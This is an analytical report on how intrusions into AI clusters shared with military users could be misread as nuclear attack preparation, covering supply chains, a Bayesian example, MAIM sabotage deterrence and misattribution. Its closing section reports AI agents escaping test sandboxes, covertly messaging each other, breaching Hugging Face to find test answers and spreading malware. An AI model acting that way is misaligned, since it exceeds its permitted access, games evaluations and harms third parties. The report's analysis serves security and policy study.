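### Nuclear weapons laboratories and factories

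In July 2025 the Energy Department, which builds and maintains American warheads, chose four of its sites for AI data centers and new power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Two of the sites do weapons work. A plant at Oak Ridge makes uranium parts for warheads, and Savannah River supplies tritium, a gas that boosts a warhead's explosive power.

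In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at two other weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. The arrangement is probably the clearest public link between a commercial AI company and nuclear weapons work. Partnerships like this led Wentz to warn that intrusions could be misread.

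Even so, these sites play no part in commanding the weapons. Destroying a warhead factory could slow production for years, but the missiles already in their silos would still work. A government would therefore have less reason to interpret an intrusion as the start of a disabling strike if it occurred at a laboratory than if it occurred in a warning or communications network.

### Chips, login systems and management software

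AI developers and armed forces buy many of the same products. Nvidia, whose chips train most leading models, is one of the eight companies that will supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and its chips also power Venado. A flaw in such a chip, or in the software that manages it, could exist in both a commercial cluster and a weapons laboratory, though hackers would still need a separate way into each.

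Login systems can give intruders a more direct route. In 2023 Chinese hackers obtained a secret key that Microsoft used to vouch for its customers' identities, and used it to forge logins and read email at the State and Commerce Departments. Both departments trusted Microsoft's identity service, so the hackers did not have to break into each one's network. The key gave them access to unclassified email, not to Microsoft's isolated classified clouds.

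Intruders have used management software to get close to the nuclear weapons complex. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had tampered with updates to SolarWinds Orion, a program that thousands of companies and agencies used to monitor their networks. The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile. The department said the malware had reached only business networks and had not affected essential national security functions.

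The SolarWinds breach shows that an intruder can use a common supplier to get into a technology company and a nuclear weapons agency in the same month, although the two share no network. The intruder seems not to have crossed from the agency's office systems into its weapons systems. But officials needed time to establish that, and until then they knew that a foreign state had got into the agency that maintains the country's warheads.

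### Engineers, contractors and remote maintenance

People who work for both commercial and military customers can link systems that are not physically connected. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. The engineers gave instructions to American "digital escorts" with security clearances, who entered the commands for them but often lacked the expertise to recognize a harmful one.

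The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, some of which directly supported military operations. Within days, Microsoft announced that it had stopped using engineers in China for this work, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review. The reports did not identify a nuclear system among those affected. The arrangement did not extend to the classified clouds, and the access route did not begin in an AI cluster. The case would matter to this question if the same engineers, or their accounts, also had access to commercial AI systems, because hackers who broke into either set of systems could then learn how to approach the other.

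Companies that put models on secret networks need employees with clearances, and some of those employees are likely to work on commercial products too. In June 2025 the Army also commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Andrew Bosworth of Meta. A spy searching the company email of any of these people for commercial secrets might come across military plans. Investigators who later saw which account the spy had opened could easily conclude that the spy was after the military plans.

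### AI and cloud computing in nuclear command modernization

The United States is replacing much of its old nuclear command equipment and plans to use AI in the process. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told senators that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making. In the statement, which Hays reproduces, he asked for data scientists and "advanced platforms across multiple classifications", and saw new digital engineering tools as a way to bring AI into nuclear systems. He also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

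Congress had taken a similar position in Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the need for people to act before a launch. Both statements limit what AI may decide, but they don't rule out running it on a commercial company's computers. Strategic Command could use AI in a rented cloud to summarize intelligence reports without violating either statement, as long as people still made the decisions.

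Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier, part of which Shanahan quotes. The disagreement may be about the word "directly", since Shanahan thought AI was almost certain to enter systems adjacent to nuclear command. The public statements do not identify a commercial model that nuclear commanders rely on.

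Public evidence of cloud computing is a little firmer for air defense. In 2023 the Air Force began equipping the centers that watch North American airspace with a cloud-based command system that combines many radar feeds and uses AI to suggest responses. These centers work for NORAD, the American and Canadian command that also warns of missile attack. The system's published role is to deal with aircraft and cruise missiles, so it is unclear whether it is part of nuclear warning.

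The strongest official evidence of overlap concerns conventional command networks. The Pentagon's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) project aims to connect sensors and forces from all the services, so that a ship, for instance, could fire at a target that an aircraft had found. The Pentagon's 2022 summary of its CJADC2 strategy lists integration with nuclear command as one of five lines of effort. Hays lists alignment with CJADC2 among the challenges of modernizing nuclear command, and warns against letting other goals dilute nuclear safety.

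Shanahan reports that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems. Integrating these systems more closely with conventional networks could give commanders more sensors and more ways to send a message if an enemy destroyed the usual ones. But it would then be harder to say that an intrusion into a conventional network had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The published strategy does not show which conventional networks connect to which nuclear ones, or how strictly the connections limit what can pass.

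Commercial AI can affect nuclear decisions even without such a connection. Palantir's Maven Smart System gives military users an AI-assisted picture of the battlefield, and Vincent reports that it has used frontier models from several companies. Shanahan cites Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the system, as a seemingly unrelated use of AI that could influence nuclear decisions. For example, a model might mistake trucks in a satellite image for missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst might repeat the error in a report that reaches the president's advisers during a crisis and shapes what they believe, even though the model has no access to nuclear command.

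The table below brings together the American links. "Isolation" covers both air gaps and separate classified copies.

| Link | Is it documented? | Does it reach a nuclear function? | Does isolation break the path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JWCC and its successor | Yes | No nuclear user named | Mostly, though the reach of common management tools is unclear |
| GenAI.mil | Yes | No, mainly office work | Yes, from classified networks |
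| Frontier models on classified networks | Yes | None named | It blocks remote entry, but not a tampered model |
| Data centers on military bases | Yes, mostly as proposals | Clear has a missile-warning radar | No shared network documented |
| Energy Department data center sites | Yes, as plans | Warhead production at two sites | Network arrangements not public |
| OpenAI model at Los Alamos | Yes | Weapons research, not command | It blocks remote entry, but not a tampered model |
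| Common chips and software | Yes | Nuclear agency's office network in 2020 | It held in 2020, by the Energy Department's account |
| China-based maintenance engineers | Yes, until 2025 | None identified | Yes, from classified clouds |
| Conventional networks feeding nuclear command | Yes, as official policy | Yes | Details not public |

### Chinese military use of commercial AI

China's government has long encouraged companies and the armed forces to share technology, a policy known as military-civil fusion. Most public evidence about military AI comes from research papers, purchasing notices and American accusations. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, for military intelligence work. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was helping China's military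 and was named more than 150 times in military purchasing records. Later that year the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused the technology company Alibaba of supporting Chinese military operations against American targets. Alibaba denied the accusation.

Little of this shows that the Chinese military uses commercial clusters. DeepSeek, like Meta, lets anyone download its models, so a military unit can run a copy on its own computers without any connection to the company. A purchasing notice that names DeepSeek may therefore show only that the military uses the same model as civilians. The accusation against Alibaba would matter more if true, because Alibaba runs one of China's largest commercial clouds, but the published reports did not establish that military work ran on the same machines as commercial AI.

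There is better evidence that China mixes nuclear and conventional forces. Its Rocket Force operates both kinds of missile, and the Pentagon believes crews of the DF-26 missile can quickly swap a conventional warhead for a nuclear one. If conventional and nuclear units share headquarters and communications, an intrusion aimed at the conventional units could also reach the nuclear ones. Public sources do not establish how much of the command network they share. Shanahan says the line between nuclear and other systems is even less clear in some nuclear-armed states than in the United States, but does not name China.

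The main official statement on the use of AI itself is the nonbinding November 2024 agreement between President Xi Jinping and President Biden that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. Like the American promises, the agreement does not cover where supporting software may run.

The evidence on China is much thinner than on the United States. American agencies publish the names of their cloud and AI suppliers, the security levels they will serve, the value of some contracts and the bases where data centers may go. For China, outsiders can identify some companies and some models, but not the networks the models run on or the barriers around them. No public evidence connects a particular Chinese AI cluster with nuclear command, but a connection could exist without outsiders knowing. American hackers who entered a commercial Chinese cluster to steal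 a model might discover only once inside that the cluster also served the Rocket Force.

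## How a defender might interpret an intrusion into an AI cluster

There are three main explanations for a foreign state's hackers being in an AI cluster. They may want to steal model weights or research, disrupt the developer's work (AI sabotage), or prepare an attack on military or nuclear systems through the cluster. A government that concludes the motive was theft has no immediate reason to fear for its nuclear forces. The danger of a misreading therefore depends on how likely officials think nuclear preparation is, and on which evidence would change their minds.

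### The evidence that each explanation predicts

Stealing a leading model's weights involves copying very large files, which causes an unusual flow of data out of the storage system unless the thief spreads it over weeks. Defenders might also notice searches through code libraries, research notes and senior researchers' email. A thief has good reason to leave the training runs alone, because a fault would lead engineers to inspect the machines.

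A saboteur has to interfere with something, such as the training data, the software that assigns work to the chips, or the saved copies from which engineers restart a run. Defenders could easily miss this interference because large training runs often fail without sabotage. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware. An engineer who already suspected sabotage could also mistake an ordinary breakdown for it.

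Hackers looking for a route into military systems would focus on the parts of the company that work with the armed forces. They might target employees with security clearances, the computers where staff prepare models for classified networks, or tools that manage both commercial and government services. They might ignore an unreleased model worth billions of dollars. Once their access was secure, they would have reason to wait before using it.

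Evidence of an intrusion can fit more than one explanation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that China could stop the United States from trusting its own AI in sensitive work by planting malicious code in an American training run, or merely by claiming to have done so. Delaney counts this as sabotage of an AI project, but the AI company's security staff would see somebody tampering with a model that the armed forces might be about to receive, and they could reasonably call that preparation against military systems.

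### The case for assuming theft

The main objection to this worry is that theft explains most intrusions into AI clusters, which contain some of the most expensive files in the world. By contrast, a water company, like the one Volt Typhoon's hackers broke into, holds little worth stealing, and anyone who breaks into a nuclear command network must have an interest in nuclear weapons. A defender who finds an intruder in an AI cluster would therefore not usually suspect preparation for an attack on nuclear command systems.

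There is plenty of evidence that Chinese organizations want American AI developers' technology. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of large-scale "distillation", which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. In the same month Anthropic accused seven China-based laboratories of copying its Claude models through proxy networks and fake accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had complained that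 such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Distillation does not require breaking into a cluster. The companies sent questions to the models through ordinary customer channels, in violation of the developers' terms. This is good evidence of a motive for theft, but little evidence of what hackers inside a cluster would be doing. It could even make theft a slightly less likely explanation for an intrusion, since a rival that can copy much of a model's ability from outside has less need to break in. The weights themselves, unreleased models and training methods would still be worth stealing.

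In May 2024 a Chinese-speaking group sent malware to fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organization, according to the security company Proofpoint (Axios, *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, 2024). That year American prosecutors also charged a former Google engineer with stealing confidential files about the company's AI data centers. He was an employee at the time of the alleged theft, so defenders had no break-in to detect.

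A more recent phishing campaign shows how easily a motive can be misjudged. In February 2026, suspected Chinese hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had approached fewer than ten people, who worked on AI regulation, export controls and national strategy. Proofpoint therefore judged that the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes policy, and that they were not after military systems or Anthropic's technology. The message to the analyst, read alone, might have suggested either of those motives.

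None of these cases involved state hackers working inside an AI cluster, but developers' defenses would probably not stop them. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights. According to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that leading laboratories were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) explains that level 3 keeps out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Because the motive for theft is strong and the defenses are weak, theft is a sensible first guess.

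Even plain theft could have military consequences. Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that the US government has its own reason to stop distillation, because the stolen capabilities could end up in Chinese military and intelligence systems. A government that took this view might react strongly to the theft of a model. But it would be worried about the balance of power in future years, so it would not need to put its nuclear forces on alert immediately.

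### Why access to the control plane fits every explanation

The objection is about what intruders usually want, but defenders also have evidence about the particular intruder they have found. The first clear evidence may well be how much access the intruder has. For example, defenders might discover that hackers have taken over the control plane, the cloud's management layer, which military customers share.

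A thief would want access to the control plane to create an account that can read the stored weights. A saboteur could use it to shut down machines in the middle of a training run. Hackers preparing an attack on the armed forces could use it to reach the cluster's military customers. All three intrusions would look much the same to defenders, who would see an unfamiliar administrator account with far too many permissions. Such a breach is a realistic possibility. In November 2026, hackers reached the control plane of the Air Force's main cloud platform, according to YAC News' *Hackers breach Air Force Cloud One administrative layer* (2026).

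Defenders would also look at what else the same hackers had been doing. In August 2026 the NSA (2026) joined a warning that a China-linked group called QTFY was targeting military organizations and critical infrastructure. If defenders found QTFY in an AI cluster, theft would be a less obvious explanation.

The use of the same software is a less reliable clue that intrusions are part of one plan. In December, The Jerusalem Post carried a report that suspected Chinese hackers had used an AI-driven tool called Artex to breach sensitive CIA and FBI networks. Artex can attack many organizations in quick succession. Investigators who found it at an AI company in the same week might assume that all the break-ins were connected, but the hackers might have had a different reason for each.

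### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can show how much discovering control-plane access should change a defender's mind. In peacetime, the defender believes there is a 90 percent chance that an intruder in an AI cluster is a thief, an 8 percent chance that the intruder is a saboteur, and a 2 percent chance that the intruder is preparing an attack on nuclear systems. Investigators then find that the intruder controls the shared control plane.

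The defender has to estimate how likely the intruder would be to have taken over the control plane under each explanation. The example uses 0.2 for thieves, because they can often get what they want through a researcher's account, and 0.5 for saboteurs. It uses 0.9 for hackers preparing an attack on nuclear systems, because they need a way to reach other customers.

Using Bayes' rule, the defender multiplies the starting belief in each explanation by the chance of the finding if that explanation were true, then divides each of the three products by their total. For nuclear preparation in peacetime, the product is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. The total is 0.18 + 0.04 + 0.018 = 0.238, and 0.018 / 0.238 is about 7.6 percent. The table shows the rest of the arithmetic, including a version that starts in a crisis.

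| | Theft | Sabotage | Nuclear preparation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding control-plane access | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Peacetime: starting belief | 90% | 8% | 2% | 100% |
| Peacetime: product | 0.180 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.238 |
| Peacetime: belief after the finding | 75.6% | 16.8% | 7.6% | 100% |
| Crisis: starting belief | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Crisis: product | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
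| Crisis: belief after the finding | 30% | 25% | 45% | 100% |
| Chance of finding that weights were copied out | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Crisis: product | 0.240 | 0.075 | 0.045 | 0.360 |
| Crisis: belief after both findings | 66.7% | 20.8% | 12.5% | 100% |

In peacetime, finding control-plane access almost quadruples the defender's estimated probability of nuclear preparation, but theft remains ten times as likely. In the crisis, the same finding makes nuclear preparation the leading explanation, at 45 percent. The results differ only because the defender's starting beliefs differ. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, since control-plane access is 4.5 times as likely under nuclear preparation as under theft.

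Investigators then discover that the intruder has copied the model's weights out of the cluster. Thieves are much more likely than other intruders to do this, so in a crisis the defender's estimate of the chance that the intrusion is preparation against nuclear command systems falls from 45 to 12.5 percent. In peacetime, the same two findings would leave that estimate at about 1 percent, below its starting value.

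### What the example assumes

The last step assumes that the two findings are independent for intruders with the same purpose. For instance, it assumes that a thief with control-plane access is no more likely to copy the weights than a thief without it. This is doubtful, because administrators' permissions make copying easier. Hackers who planned to tamper with the military's version of a model might also take a copy to practice on. If the chance that they would do so were 0.4 instead of 0.1, finding that the weights had been copied would lower the defender's estimate of the probability of nuclear preparation during a crisis only to about 36 percent. An attacker who understood how defenders reason might copy the weights just to look like a thief.

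The example also assumes that the intruder has exactly one of the three purposes, although a state could steal a model and keep its access for later use. It leaves out preparation against purely conventional forces, which would produce much the same evidence and would account for some of the 45 percent. It also leaves out intruders that no state sent. For example, OpenAI said in July 2026 that its own models had escaped from a test and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

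Even with these simplifications, the example shows why time for forensic work matters. To find out whether weights left the cluster, analysts have to reconstruct its network traffic, perhaps from logs that the intruder has edited. Leaders who must decide before the analysts finish would act on a belief of 45 percent, which might fall to 12.5 percent if they could wait.

A hurried official could also mistake an unfinished search for a negative result, because a briefer who says "no sign of theft" could mean either. If analysts established that nobody had copied the weights, the official's estimate of the probability that the intruder was preparing to act against nuclear command systems should rise from 45 to about 63 percent. The estimate should move much less if analysts had only failed to find any copying so far.

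A defender's starting beliefs depend on who is making the judgment as well as on events. A company's security team deals with thieves and would probably begin near the peacetime figures, while a military staff that has spent a week preparing for war would not. The AI race may make such preparations more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

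### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A defender should consider sabotage a more likely explanation for an intrusion if states have a reason to sabotage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think they do, and in 2025 proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, it might develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals and even defeated their nuclear deterrents. Those rivals could not rely on promises of restraint, so they would threaten to disable the project before it succeeded.

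Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works through prevention, although its name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

The proposal includes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. States would begin with espionage to learn what their rivals were building. They could then covertly degrade training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and finally damage data centers physically. This arrangement stays stable only if each side recognizes the other's actions as limited moves against an AI project rather than the start of a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja's remedies for such misreading include agreed escalation ladders, talks about which AI projects are unacceptable,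 and inspections or other checks on data centers.

They also think states are likely to prepare for sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as policy. In their view, a cyber command "does not need much excuse to develop attacks against AI data centers", because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of its job even when little is at stake.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and, if they did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of attacks that cause such a delay is therefore 42 percent, and the chance that the United States also backs down is about 25 percent. These are one researcher's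 guesses about the coming years, and they do not measure what share of intrusions would be sabotage. But a defender who accepted them could not dismiss sabotage as an explanation for an intrusion.

### Observability and unclear thresholds

Writing in AI Frontiers, Arnold doubts that states could identify dangerous AI projects well enough to sabotage only those. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm can matter just as much and is harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and at least a dozen American laboratories are working on advanced models. In Arnold's hypothetical example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a push toward superintelligence and sabotages it.

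Better observation would require more spying. Arnold thinks monitoring a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some espionage during the Cold War, but it is unclear whether today's rivals would do the same in AI laboratories.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and that MAIM at least offers ways to reduce it, such as inspections. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger. But until states agree to inspections, they would still have to learn about each other's projects largely by breaking in.

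Other critics object that nobody knows which AI developments would provoke sabotage. AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could keep making its training runs a little larger without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a clearly communicated red line as a condition of successful deterrence and finds that MAIM does not yet meet the conditions for stability.

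Hendrycks and Khoja respond that their red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human involvement. MIRI's David Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, it would take months to years. They also argue that vague threats can deter. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

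If talks fail, they say, a state can use early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. But a government that disrupted a training run to communicate "stop this research" would be relying on the victim to understand the message. If the cluster also served the armed forces, the victim might conclude that the government was testing its ability to disable military systems. Explaining the attack through diplomatic channels would help, but the government would have to admit responsibility.

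Critics and defenders of MAIM also disagree about whether states need to know who carried out an attack. Wildeford and Delaney count the difficulty of identifying attackers as a weakness of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say the attacker's identity does not matter, because the risk of losing the project deters a state regardless of who might destroy it. They may be right about deterrence, but a defender who wants to know whether an intrusion threatens nuclear forces needs some idea of who is behind it. If the hackers might work for someone else, a rival's well-known interest in AI sabotage does little to reassure the defender that the target is AI rather than nuclear forces.

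### Would an expectation of sabotage make misreading less likely?

If governments expected their rivals to interfere with AI projects, officials who found destructive software in a cluster would have an obvious explanation that did not involve nuclear weapons. Suppose that, in the worked example, this expectation moved ten percentage points of the starting belief in a crisis from nuclear preparation to sabotage, leaving theft at 60 percent, sabotage at 30 and nuclear preparation at 10. After investigators found control-plane access, the belief in nuclear preparation would be 0.09 / 0.36, or 25 percent, instead of 45 percent.

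A state cannot credibly threaten sabotage without the means to carry it out, so it would want to gain deep access to its rivals' clusters years in advance and keep it. Defenders would then find more intruders, and more of those intruders would be capable of serious damage.

A policy of sabotage could make each intrusion easier to interpret but still raise the overall risk of a misreading, because defenders would find more intrusions. Suppose that without the policy, defenders would find one intrusion during a crisis and have a 10 percent chance of misreading it. If the policy halved that chance but led them to find five intrusions, the chance of misreading at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. This calculation treats the five judgments as independent. In practice, officials who had correctly identified one intrusion as sabotage might recognize the others more easily, or a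 second discovery might convince them that an attack was under way.

Supporters of MAIM also have a reason to keep AI clusters somewhat vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might advise developers against pursuing level 5 security, the highest level, so that rivals could see more and have less need for missiles. This advice is hard to reconcile with military use of the same companies' models, because a weakness that let China monitor or disrupt a training run could also let it tamper with a model before it reaches a classified network.

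Sabotage is also a less comforting explanation than theft, because officials who correctly identified an intrusion as AI sabotage might still worry about what would come next. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions starts with cyberattacks on training runs but includes missile strikes on data centers and, at the extreme, nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy electronics. Delaney also notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it could seem more escalatory than the attacker intended. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* adds that states' red lines on AI are unclear, so the attacker might not know how strongly the victim would react.

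The two effects are also unlikely to begin at the same time. A state can place hackers in a rival's clusters secretly and without anyone's agreement, but the reassuring effect requires officials on both sides to know about AI sabotage, expect it and believe that it would stay limited. Wildeford and Delaney observed in 2025 that states did not yet have any such shared understanding. Until they do, preparations for AI sabotage would give defenders more intrusions to interpret while doing little to help them interpret those intrusions correctly.

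## Accidental spread and mistaken authorship

Officials can raise a false alarm about an intrusion without misjudging the intruder's intent. Malware can spread to networks its makers never meant to enter, and defenders can blame the wrong government for a break-in. Acton treats both as ways a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that an adversary is attacking its nuclear forces. A government could therefore be accused even if it had strictly forbidden its hackers to touch nuclear networks.

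### How malware gets where nobody sent it

In Acton's example of accidental spread, an operation targets purely conventional military networks, but a design flaw, poor intelligence or an operator's mistake lets the malware into a network that also serves nuclear forces. Defenders who find it there may well take it for a deliberate attack.

Such accidents are harder to predict with malware than with bombs. A bomb does its damage near where it lands, so planners can estimate how likely it is to miss and what it would hit instead. Malware spreads through connections between networks, which attackers know only from intelligence that is hard to check for completeness. They usually can't test the malware on the real target, because a victim who noticed the test would cut off their access.

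The best-known case of uncontrolled spread is NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, hidden in an update to a tax program that many businesses there used. It copied itself across office networks using stolen passwords and a hacking tool leaked from the NSA, and made the data on each infected machine unrecoverable. International companies had linked their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks, so within hours the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug company Merck had lost computers around the world. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The hackers may not have cared about foreign victims, but they probably did not mean to hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, which also reported an attack.

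NotPetya showed how malware can spread between organizations that trust each other, first through a supplier's software update and then through passwords that worked in more than one office. There is no public evidence that it reached a nuclear command network.

Malware could spread this way from an AI cluster only if it could copy itself. Thieves have little use for self-copying, which makes malware more likely to be discovered, so the danger comes mainly from sabotage of AI. Malware that disrupts training might, for instance, attack the software that assigns work to Nvidia chips. If it found a way into a weapons laboratory with the same chips and software, it could attack that software there too.

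A shared management tool would be the most direct route for malware to spread from commercial to government machines. If administrators used one tool to install software on both, malware that took over the tool could install itself on both. The Pentagon plans to manage several companies' clouds with common tools, but no public document describes a tool that also covers commercial AI clusters.

Malware could spread through login systems only if the government network accepted an account that the malware had captured in the cluster. This could happen if an engineer used the same account for commercial and military work, and using separate accounts would prevent it.

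A shared supplier is a more realistic route, because both networks can install the same tampered update without being connected to each other. In the SolarWinds case, about 18,000 customers received the Russian malware, but the hackers then broke into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. An official who found the malware in just one network might reasonably have thought that Russia had chosen that network, even though most recipients received the malware only because they used a popular product.

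Isolation blocks malware that needs a live connection, and it can delay malware that arrives in an update. NotPetya did most of its damage within hours, so an isolated network whose staff held every update for a week would probably have escaped. The SolarWinds malware stayed hidden for about nine months, so a week's delay would not have kept it out. On an isolated network it could not have contacted the hackers or received their commands, but the defenders would still have found foreign malware on a secret system.

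Acton doubts that states have isolated their nuclear networks completely. Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so the networks for nuclear and conventional missions may connect at these delivery systems.

Malware could get from a commercial AI cluster into a nuclear command system only through several unlikely failures. It could more easily reach an ordinary military network or the office computers of a weapons laboratory. If the same malware had turned up in factories and shipping companies, and those victims reported it quickly, defenders would have a good clue that the infection was accidental.

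### Blaming the wrong state

Mistaken authorship is a danger because several states may be preparing for war with the same adversary at once. Acton notes that China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to get into American nuclear networks. If the United States found malware there during a crisis with one of them, it might not know at first which was responsible. Investigators usually become more accurate and more confident as they work, but leaders might feel they had to act before the investigation ended, and assume the culprit was the state they were already confronting.

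During the Cold War, American strategists occasionally worried that China might fire nuclear weapons at one or both superpowers to start a war between them. Acton calls that fear absurd, since China had no interest in such a war, but thinks a third party could now start one by accident. Acton is unsure how strong the pressure to escalate would be. Leaders who knew they might be blaming the wrong state could hold back, but an intrusion could also look like the first move in an all-out attempt to disarm them.

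In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, American officials wrongly suspected Iraq of hacking the Defense Department (National Security Archive, 2023). Iraq had barred United Nations weapons inspectors from several sites, and the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the region. From February 1, hackers broke into at least 11 unclassified Defense Department systems, many of them at air bases. Investigators traced part of the hackers' route through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq.

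The timing, the targets and the route all pointed to Baghdad. The hackers had reached only unclassified systems, but the CIA director, George Tenet, told senators that they included logistics and administrative systems that the armed forces needed in order to deploy troops. After three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in California and an older Israeli teenager who had guided them. (Acton also mentions a Canadian.)

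Officials disagreed about how firmly they had blamed Iraq. Acton quotes the White House official Richard Clarke as saying they had "assumed" it was Baghdad. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, remembered more doubt. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) reports him saying that after about a week officials were convinced it was "probably hackers", but could not be sure because part of the trail led overseas.

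The United States did not retaliate against Iraq for the break-ins, and a deal that the UN secretary-general negotiated in late February averted the bombing for the time being. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The case is good evidence that officials can suspect the wrong state in a crisis, but it does not show that they would escalate because of that mistake.

The same mistake about an intrusion into an AI cluster would also distort defenders' judgment of the intruder's purpose. They would more readily suspect preparation for an attack if they thought the intruder was the state their armed forces might soon be fighting.

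### AI agents that nobody sent

In 2026, AI companies disclosed intrusions by AI models that no government or criminal had sent. That July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of them got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were AI agents, meaning they could carry out long series of actions without human direction.

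The agents worked on separate machines with no direct internet access, but all the machines needed an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents found flaws in this service and used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet, which shows how a shared service can undermine isolation.

On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face passwords and similar credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Over the next few days the agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers, took a limited amount of private data and gained access to its messaging platform. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

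Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken in. OpenAI's security staff did not investigate until July 19, when an automatic alert flagged unusual activity on their network. The next day they connected that activity with the break-in at Hugging Face, nine days after the agents had first run code there. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the internet without permission, but the staff who later handled the security problem did not understand what this meant.

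OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during those runs. The models had instructions to attack fictional companies, and their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

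Another model spread malware by accident. It wrote a malicious software package for a fictional company to install and uploaded it to a real public software library. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company the model had no prior information about. The model stole that company's login details and used them to get further into its systems.

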